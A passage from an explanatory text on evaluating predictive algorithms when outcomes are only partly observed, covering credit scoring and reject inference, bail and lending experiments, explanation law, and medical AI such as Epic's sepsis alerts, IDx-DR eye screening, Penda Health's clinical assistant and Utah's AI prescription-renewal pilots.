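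Applicants' decisions act as a filter, as the lender's do. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) points out that applicants decide whether to accept the terms they are offered, and may do so for reasons that nobody records.

### Filling the gap

Lenders have long used reject inference to estimate how rejected applicants would have behaved. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) describes versions that reweight the granted loans to resemble the rejected applications, or extrapolate from the granted loans to the rejected applications. In the example, both would assign the 700 refused applicants a 3% risk, because their recorded data are identical to those of the 300 approved applicants. These methods can correct for differences in the recorded data, but the phone call was not recorded.

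*Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (Kozodoi, 2019) reports better results on real credit data from a method that labels some of the rejected cases itself and retrains on them. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026), however, returns to a German bank's 9,780 applications, of which the bank accepted 4,000, and concludes that the data do not determine the quantity that reject inference is supposed to correct. It also cites a 2026 finding by Scarone and Baeza-Yates that repeated retraining with such methods can raise accuracy while the share of defaulters the model catches collapses, a kind of failure that high accuracy can also hide with rare diseases.

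Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, instead use credit reports to see how rejected applicants repay other debts. A person refused a mortgage may still have a credit card, for example. This gives evidence about the rejected applicants themselves, though keeping up with a card is easier than keeping up with a mortgage.

The most direct solution is to lend to a random sample of the people the model would refuse. In the example, 100 such loans would result in 20 defaults and lose the lender about $96,000, but would show that the true risk was nearer 20% than 3%. Much of medicine lacks this option, because doctors can't send home a random sample of patients they believe to be dangerously ill.

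### Learning from lenient decision-makers

When several people decide similar cases, comparing the lenient with the strict fills in some of the missing outcomes. Suppose a bank assigns 1,000 applicants at random to each of two officers (invented numbers). The lenient officer grants 900 loans, of which 60 default. The strict one grants 700, of which 35 default. The bank then uses a model to remove the 200 riskiest of the lenient officer's 900 loans. Because the remaining 700 loans were all granted, the bank knows how many defaulted without guessing. If only 25 did, the model has done better than the strict officer at the same approval rate.

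Researchers call this contraction. It depends on applicants being randomly assigned to officers, since otherwise the lenient officer may have had safer applicants. It also tests the model only on applicants the lenient officer approved. If that officer turned down 100 people because of something missing from the model's data, the model might do worse on its own.

The standard study of this problem, *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018), examined bail decisions, in which American judges jail or release defendants before trial. Nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released. But courts assigned cases to judges almost at random, so researchers could compare an algorithm with stricter judges. According to *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023), this method, called contraction, showed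 that algorithms could outperform some of the judges.

In one of Kleinberg and colleagues' simulations, following the algorithm would have cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. They also checked whether the judges might have been pursuing other goals, such as preventing violent crime, and found reductions in every category of crime. However, these gains are simulated. A policy that jails the same number of people but chooses them differently must release some whom the judges jailed, and the simulation has to estimate how those people would have behaved because contraction provides no information about them.

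Ashesh Rambachan later estimated that at least 20% of New York City judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct, as Courthouse News reported in *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*. The estimate supports correcting some judges more clearly than it supports replacing them all.

Banks can't always use the bail study's method. Many applications aren't randomly assigned to loan officers, and a lender that applies one strict cutoff to everyone makes no lenient decisions below it. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gets exact answers only by making two assumptions. The first is that the recorded data account for who was selected, which is false if the officer's phone call affected the decision but wasn't recorded. The second is that every kind of case had some chance of selection, which is false under a strict cutoff.

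### Two million applications assigned by lottery

A lender can avoid much of this difficulty by randomly assigning new applications to a model or to people and comparing the results. The comparison shows which method produces better loans, even though the lender never learns how the refused applicants would have behaved.

Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2021), in *Rise of the Machines*, report that one of the ten largest American car lenders randomly assigned applications after introducing an automated system in 2013. Each of about two million applications had an equal chance of going to the machine or a human underwriter, and about 140,000 led to loans. Profit on the machine's loans was 2.7 percentage points higher than the 26.4% on the underwriters' loans, a relative gain of 10.2%. The machine's borrowers were 1.6 points less likely to default, a relative reduction of 6.8%, although they paid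 interest rates 0.44 points higher. These are averages per loan, so the total profit from each half also depends on how many loans it produced.

Many of the loans were still running when the data ended. Among the 18,887 loans not cut off by the end of the data, the profit gap was similar, at 2.5 points.

The machine outperformed the underwriters on difficult loans, where people often expect human judgement to matter most. According to the published version of *Rise of the Machines*, the two did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans, but on riskier and more complex ones the underwriters' results fell sharply while the machine's stayed fairly stable.

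Part of the machine's lead had little to do with forecasting. Lenders compete for car loans, and this one restricted how far high-risk borrowers could borrow above 125% of the car's value. Just below that limit, the underwriters lent to riskier borrowers at lower interest rates, as one would expect from people trying to win business. After three years, the default rate on these loans was eight percentage points lower for the machine than for the underwriters. Changing the underwriters' incentives might have produced some of the same improvement.

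### When the lender knows something extra

Costello, Down and Mehta (2020), in *Machine plus man*, ran an experiment whose results favoured human discretion. The lenders were 428 companies that sell goods to other businesses on credit. All received a risk score and a suggested credit limit for each customer from a neural network run by the firm Credit2B. A random half also got a slider for adjusting the limit "to incorporate your expertise and private information". Many lenders could already depart from the suggested limits to some extent, so the experiment compared more discretion with less, rather than people with a machine.

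*Machine + Man*, a 2019 draft, reports that lenders given extra discretion through a slider had a 13% larger fall in payment defaults, defined as overdue bills, than lenders without it. The benefit came almost entirely from private companies without social media accounts. The slider made no detectable difference for public companies or for private ones with an online presence.

In the draft, discretion worsened the payment records of customers that several suppliers were competing for, although total orders grew much faster for the lenders with the slider. These lenders may have knowingly accepted more risk to win sales, which a model trained only to predict late payment would not do. The published abstract reports instead that the effects were more pronounced in competitive markets, so this finding is less settled than the one about obscure companies. The follow-up also lasted only two months,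 and Costello and colleagues had not registered the subgroups in advance.

The two experiments' results on hard cases seem to conflict because "hard" meant different things in each. A car-loan underwriter mostly has the file that the dealer sent, and the model can use much of that too. A supplier may have visited the customer's premises or know what the customer plans to order next month, which is the kind of extra information in Meehl's broken-leg example.

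*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) finds the same pattern at a company that lends to small businesses. Loan officers added more profit to an AI's recommendations when they used more "soft" information (impressions and facts that don't fit in a database), and less when their own interests conflicted with the lender's. How officers are told to use the advice also seems to matter. In a field experiment by Tian Lu, which ASU News describes in *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when they were encouraged to question the AI's recommendations instead of accepting them automatically.

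### Who gains from a better model

A more accurate model lowers some applicants' estimated risk and raises others'. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an old model gives 100 applicants a 10% risk each, and a better one gives 60 of them 5% and the other 40 17.5%. The average is still 10%, but 60 people now get cheaper loans and 40 get more expensive ones or none. If most members of a minority group are among the 40, the group loses on average even though the predictions have improved.

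*Predictably Unequal?* (Fuster et al., 2022) found, using American mortgage data, that Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to gain when machine learning replaced a traditional default model. This was mainly because the new model could fit the relation between finances and default more flexibly, and less because it could infer a borrower's race from other data. Removing variables that reveal race would therefore leave most of the effect.

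Blattner and Nelson found that credit scores predict default less precisely for historically underserved groups, chiefly because their credit files contain less information. A careful borrower and a careless one who have each had only one credit card for a year may look the same, and both get a middling score. The careful one is more likely to fall below the cutoff than an equally careful person with a long record. A better algorithm can't do much about this, because the information isn't in the file. Refusing these borrowers also makes the problem worse, since people who can't borrow have no chance to build a record.

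### Scores in two crises

The calculation with 10,000 independent loans shows why lenders could tolerate individual mistakes, but a recession makes many borrowers default at once. The model may still rank borrowers as accurately as before while the default rate at every score rises, so a cutoff that was profitable last year loses money.

In the years before 2008, the way lenders used credit scores also changed how the scores related to default. Mortgage lenders sold many of their loans to investors, and a FICO score of 620 became the rule-of-thumb cutoff for loans that were easy to sell. Benjamin Keys and colleagues found in 2010 that the number of loans jumped just above 620, and that these loans defaulted more often than those just below. This is probably because lenders checked applicants less carefully when they expected to sell the loan.

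Uday Rajan, Amit Seru and Vikrant Vig described the wider consequence in *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure* (2015). As lenders sold more loans, they paid less attention to information they didn't have to report to investors. Borrowers with the same reported figures therefore became riskier over time. A model fitted to loans from the earlier period underpredicted later defaults, especially among borrowers for whom the unreported information mattered most. Reliance on the reported figures had helped to cause this concept shift. A hospital could face a similar shift if doctors stopped recording or checking things that its model doesn't use.

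The pandemic distorted scores differently. American lenders and the government let millions of borrowers postpone payments, and credit reports generally still listed borrowers as up to date if they had been before. Together with stimulus payments, this raised many scores while incomes were becoming less secure, so a clean record became weaker evidence that someone could afford their debts.

Khoei compared automated and human underwriting of car loans before and after the pandemic began. Nissan's and Volkswagen's finance companies were more likely to automate a decision when the borrower's score was above certain cutoffs, such as 720 at Nissan. Borrowers just above and just below a cutoff are otherwise similar, so differences in their default rates can be attributed to automation. Khoei found no significant difference for loans made before the pandemic. For loans made after it began, the estimated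 default rate within three years was 14.3 percentage points higher with automation.

That figure is hard to take literally, because only 2.7% of loans in the sample defaulted within three years. Crossing a cutoff raised the chance of automation by only about eight percentage points, so the method turns small differences in default rates into large, uncertain estimates. In a broader comparison, default rates rose by 2.6 percentage points more at fully automated lenders than at lenders that used both methods. This estimate is more plausible, although the two groups of lenders may differ in other ways.

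Human underwriters had responded to the pandemic with smaller loans, shorter terms and lower loan-to-value ratios. Khoei suggests that the underwriters discounted the inflated scores and anticipated layoffs, while the models needed repayment data that did not exist yet. The gap later narrowed, probably because lenders retrained their models. But lenders that used both methods moved only 2.6% of their loans from machines to people, partly because their underwriters had no time for more. Handing cases back to people in a crisis therefore requires enough staff to review them.

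### The right to a reason

American law has required lenders to explain refusals since the 1970s. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its regulations, a rejected applicant is entitled to the specific principal reasons, and "you did not reach our qualifying score" is not enough. A lender using a points-based scorecard can find the reasons by checking where the applicant lost the most points, but one using a complex model needs a method of attributing the result to the inputs and has to make sure the attribution is accurate.

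In 2022 the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) told lenders in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* that using a complex algorithm did not excuse them from giving specific reasons. The bureau withdrew the circular and many other documents on May 12, 2025 (*Withdrawn Guidance*), but the Act and its regulations remain in force. Venable's *CFPB Withdraws Guidance Documents* (2025) warns companies that state and federal enforcement and private lawsuits will continue, and that courts may already have adopted some of the withdrawn positions. In late 2026, lenders must therefore still give applicants reasons, but they have less official guidance on how to derive them from a complex model.

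In the European Union, two court rulings have extended data protection law to credit scores. The first, in December 2023, concerned the German credit agency SCHUFA, which had argued that it only supplied a score and that the bank made the decision. The EU Court of Justice held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. EU law allows such decisions only under certain conditions, such as explicit consent. In practice, a lender can't avoid the rule by adding an employee who nearly always follows the score.

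The second ruling, in February 2025, involved Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Showing how different data would have changed the result might be enough, but handing over a formula would not. If the company claims a trade secret, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

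The EU's AI Act classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, with an exception for detecting financial fraud, as Leaseurope explains in *New application dates high risk AI system rules*. The requirements for these high-risk systems, which include human oversight, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amendment now in force has postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

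## Diagnosis outside radiology: sepsis alerts, eye screening and language models in clinics

A hospital may never learn which patients its model missed, whereas a lender eventually sees which loans go unpaid. The evidence a hospital has before it starts using a model therefore matters more. For some systems that evidence was the developer's own figures, and for others it was a trial in the kind of clinic where the system would be used.

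### Epic's sepsis alerts

Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection in which organs begin to fail, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, whose medical-records software many American hospitals use, released a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model with little evidence for it beyond Epic's own figures.

In 2021, researchers led by Andrew Wong at the University of Michigan tested the model on their hospital's patients. It distinguished patients with sepsis from the rest much less accurately than Epic had reported. It missed most sepsis cases and raised alerts for many patients who never developed sepsis. Epic disputed the result, arguing that the researchers had not tuned the model as hospitals should before using it. Outside tests of the first version have produced AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to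 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

The model used antibiotic orders as an input, which was probably a flaw. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so the model could be credited with predicting sepsis that the doctor had recognised, when an alert would be too late to help.

Epic released a second version in 2022 without this flaw, and hospitals can tune it on their own past patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) compared the two versions on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. The new version's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and the old one's from 0.65 to 0.84. This time Epic's own figures, 0.83 to 0.86, were about right. To compare the sites, the researchers set each site's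 alert threshold so that the new version caught 60% of the sepsis cases they counted.

| New version | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold needed (scores run from 0 to 100) | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Alerts per case starting within 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |
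| Sepsis cases left out of the count | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught far fewer than 60% of its cases. The last row covers patients who had sepsis within the first hour but no blood count yet, because Epic advises against using the scores that early without one. If we count these patients as missed, the model caught only 42% of all sepsis cases at Michigan and 54% at Emory, the best of the four sites.

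Staff would also still have to handle or silence 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that begins in the next 12 hours. Muting repeat alerts for eight hours reduces their number but doesn't make the remaining alerts more accurate.

Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors had taken cultures and given antibiotics, which left out cases that everyone missed. An alert could also prompt a doctor to order both, which would make the alert look correct. This effect was probably small, because sepsis rates stayed about the same after the new version arrived. The researchers did not measure whether the alerts saved lives.

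Despite better evidence, more than 100 organisations still used the original model as of August 2025, while 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the new version.

### Eye screening with targets set in advance

Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness, but fewer than half of Americans with diabetes have their eyes examined as often as doctors recommend. IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, analyses photographs of the retina in a primary care office and determines, without a specialist, whether the patient should see one. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports a test of the system at ten primary care sites. The researchers froze the system and discussed the targets with the FDA before the test. Abràmoff founded the company that makes the system.

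Staff at those sites took the photographs after four hours of training. For the reference standard, professional photographers took images covering more than twice as much of the retina, and a specialist reading centre graded them.

| | Target | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 85% | 87.2% | 81.8% to 91.2% |
| Specificity | 82.5% | 90.7% | 88.3% to 92.7% |

The system met both targets, though the confidence interval for sensitivity extends below 85%. An almost identical system had reached 97% sensitivity on a laboratory dataset. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the drop to the stricter reference standard, less experienced photographers, and less selective recruitment of patients. A clinic that relied on the laboratory figure would have expected the system to miss about one case in 33, but in the trial it missed about one in eight.

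Most of the missed cases were mild. The system found all 16 patients with the most advanced form of the disease, and 37 of the 38 whose photographs showed vision-threatening disease. When the researchers added patients whose swelling appeared only on a more detailed scan, it found 47 of the combined 51. These groups are small, but the counts are useful because overall sensitivity does not distinguish mild cases from severe ones.

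Before making a diagnosis, the system checks whether the photographs are good enough. If they aren't, the operator learns within seconds whether the problem is the field of view or the image quality, and can try again or use drops to widen the pupils. About 65% of patients needed only one attempt, and 24% needed drops. The system still gave no diagnosis for 33 of 852 patients (4%). Ten of them had the disease, so a clinic should not treat a missing result as a negative one.

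The task is also narrow. The FDA authorised the system in 2018 for adults with diabetes and no previous diagnosis of retinal disease. A positive result leads to an eye examination, not directly to treatment, so a false alarm means an unnecessary examination. But a negative result applies only to diabetic eye disease, and a patient might wrongly take it to mean that their eyes are healthy. The system didn't flag six of the 11 patients with an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma.

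Even for this one disease, performance depends on the grading scheme used to define it. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management* reports that sensitivity in a Dutch test was 91% under one scheme and 68% under another.

The manufacturer accepts liability by contract, which *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* calls innovative but exceptional. Liability gives the manufacturer a financial reason to keep the system within its limits. The arrangement also suits the setting, because a family doctor who can't read retinal photographs can't check the result.

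### Photographs that the system refused

Google's eye-screening system had also done well in retrospective tests before clinics in Thailand began using it. Emma Beede and colleagues at Google observed its use there and reported in 2020 that it rejected many of the nurses' photographs as too poor to grade, often because the rooms were not dark enough. Patients whose photographs it rejected had to see a specialist elsewhere, even if the nurse thought the picture showed a healthy eye, and for some this meant a long journey. Slow internet connections also delayed the results.

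These extra referrals can nearly double the total. In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 patients have the disease, and a system with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity grades everyone and refers 180 people. If it instead rejects a random fifth of the photographs and the clinic refers those patients, referrals rise to 344. Accuracy measured only on gradable photographs would be the same in both cases.

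In 2022, Paisan Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues reported better results from a prospective study in Thailand's national screening programme, where the system was about as accurate as retina specialists. So the algorithm could work in Thai clinics, but its earlier accuracy on stored photographs hadn't shown whether the clinics could supply photographs it would accept.

### A language model as a safety net in Nairobi

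Clinics have used language models mostly to give advice. Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in Nairobi, built a tool called AI Consult on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Clinicians still make every decision, but the tool checks their notes during the visit and shows green for no concerns, yellow for advice they may ignore, and red for a warning they must read before continuing.

Clinicians had to open an earlier version of Penda's tool themselves and used it in only about 60% of visits, so the new version runs automatically. In early tests it gave advice when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and was reluctant to change it. Penda therefore moved the checks earlier. It also made the red warnings less frequent, because clinicians may start ignoring a tool that interrupts too often.

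*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared clinicians with and without an AI decision-support tool across 39,849 visits. The researchers came from Penda and OpenAI, but independent physicians judged the clinicians' errors from the records.

| Type of error | Relative reduction with AI | Visits per error avoided |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 32% | 11 |
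| Choosing tests | 10% | 28 |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 18 |
| Treatment | 13% | 14 |

These figures imply that, without the tool, reviewers found a diagnostic error in about a third of visits and a treatment error in more than half. A clinic with fewer errors might gain less from it. Most of Penda's clinicians are clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship.

The reviewers saw only the written record, so better notes could account for some of the improvement. The largest reduction was in history-taking errors, where a clinician who asked a question but didn't write down the answer would appear to have made an error. Better notes are less likely to explain the fall in inappropriate prescriptions. When GPT-4.1 did the grading instead of physicians, the benefit looked larger, with 22% fewer treatment errors. This is a reason for caution about studies in which one language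 model grades work that another has influenced.

Patients' outcomes did not clearly improve. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that was not statistically significant. The tool may still affect health, because reliably detecting a difference of that size would have required reaching about 24,000 patients in each group, more than the study included. Many patients in primary care also recover whatever the clinician does. Safety reports included no case in which the tool's advice had actively caused harm.

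### Staged oversight in Utah

The Utah pilots go beyond advice. The state can suspend certain licensing rules for a company for 12 months while it collects data. Doctronic renews prescriptions for nearly 200 common drugs, Legion renews prescriptions for psychiatric drugs such as antidepressants, and Nolla Health runs the acne pilot. The table combines the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) with information on Legion from the Utah Department of Commerce and on Nolla from Bruce.

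| | Physician approves first | Physician reviews afterwards | Later checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | First 250 patients | Next 1,000 | 5–10% of renewals each month |
| Legion | First 250 requests | Next 1,000 | Random monthly sample |
| Nolla | First 100 patients | Up to the 500th | Weekly sample |

If physicians find no serious error among Nolla's first 100 patients, the true rate could still be almost 3%, by the rule of three. The upper limit falls to 0.6% after 500 patients without a serious error, and to 0.24% after Doctronic's 1,250.

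Whether that is low enough depends on how much harm an error could do. *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* (Sunil, 2026) reports that Nolla's AI can prescribe only topical treatments. Many of its mistakes would probably cause irritation or delay better treatment, so a few hundred cases may be a reasonable start. Doctronic's list includes blood thinners and flecainide, a drug for abnormal heart rhythms. If its system made a dangerous mistake in one of every 1,000 renewals, there would be a 29% chance that the first 1,250 renewals included no such mistake.

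Those 1,250 patients are also only about six per drug. A mistake that affects one rarely requested drug may not occur until after physicians stop checking every case, and sampling is unlikely to find it quickly. If the system made two dangerous mistakes in a month, a random check of 10% of renewals would miss both 81% of the time.

A few hundred cases are more useful for measuring how often physicians agree with the AI. Legion must reach more than 98% agreement in its first stage and more than 99% in its second. A system with a true agreement rate of 97% would have about a 13% chance of passing the first stage and almost no chance of passing the second. Doctronic's agreement lists what the company must measure but sets no pass marks. *Utah Sandbox Approves AI Prescription Refills* (Yesil, 2026) reports that in Doctronic's early data, physicians agreed with the AI in 91% of cases at first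 and 97% after a second review, both below the rates Legion must reach.

Yesil points out that agreement between physicians and the AI does not prove that automated renewals prevent harm over time. Both could overlook the same drug interaction, and some disagreements may be harmless. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy had received no reports of serious safety incidents, and Doctronic had rated the disagreements it reported as "minor-to-moderate risk" at most. The office also did not yet have robust evidence that the system benefited patients.

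Doctronic's evidence before launch was weaker than IDx-DR's. Its proposal relied on a company study of 500 urgent-care visits in which the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's 99.2% of the time. Those visits were for new complaints, but the pilot covers prescription renewals, where the important question is whether an existing drug is still safe and effective.

### The medical board's objection

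In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot, which they had learned of only after it began. They argued that each renewal is a clinical decision, because a physician has to look for side effects and new drug interactions and check that the treatment still works. Without that assessment, patients could stay on an unsuitable drug for months or years. Perrone (2026) reports in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* that none of the five AI specialists overseeing the programme was a doctor.

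The state refused the next day. According to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, and the AI must ask about side effects, interactions and allergies and send complex cases to a physician. It may not change a dose or renew a controlled substance. The state continued mainly because a physician was still approving every renewal.

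That answers the objection for the first stage but not for the later ones, which are the purpose of the pilot. Doctronic has a better defence in its proposal, which says that clinicians often renew prescriptions without contacting the patient. If so, the AI's questions might be more thorough than current practice, and the board was comparing the AI with an ideal. But the agreement doesn't require anyone to measure how often ordinary renewals by doctors cause harm, so the pilot may end without showing which side was right.

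Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes a draft state law of November 24, 2026 that would set a stricter standard for oversight. Under the draft, a clinician's review is "meaningful" only if the clinician evaluates the specific output before it reaches the patient and can reject it. Reviewing outputs afterwards or checking only a sample doesn't count. The second and third stages of all three pilots would not meet this standard, and such systems could operate only under a temporary agreement with the state.

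The draft would also make whoever controls such a system, including its developer, liable for malpractice as a health care provider. A milder version of this rule already applies to the acne pilot. Its contract, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), bars Nolla from using its terms of service to disclaim liability for harm from the AI's outputs.

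For systems that only advise, the draft would presume that a clinician who followed a wrong output had met the standard of care, unless a reasonable clinician could have detected the error. Clinicians who reject advice risk being blamed more if the advice was right. Nonalgorithmic cites an experiment in which 652 adults considered a malpractice case against a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. Without AI in the case, 56.3% sided with the patient, compared with 72.9% when an AI had flagged the bleed. When participants also learned that half of the AI's flags were false alarms, 48.8% sided with the patient. If hospitals record how often their systems raise false alarms, doctors may therefore find it easier to disagree with those systems.
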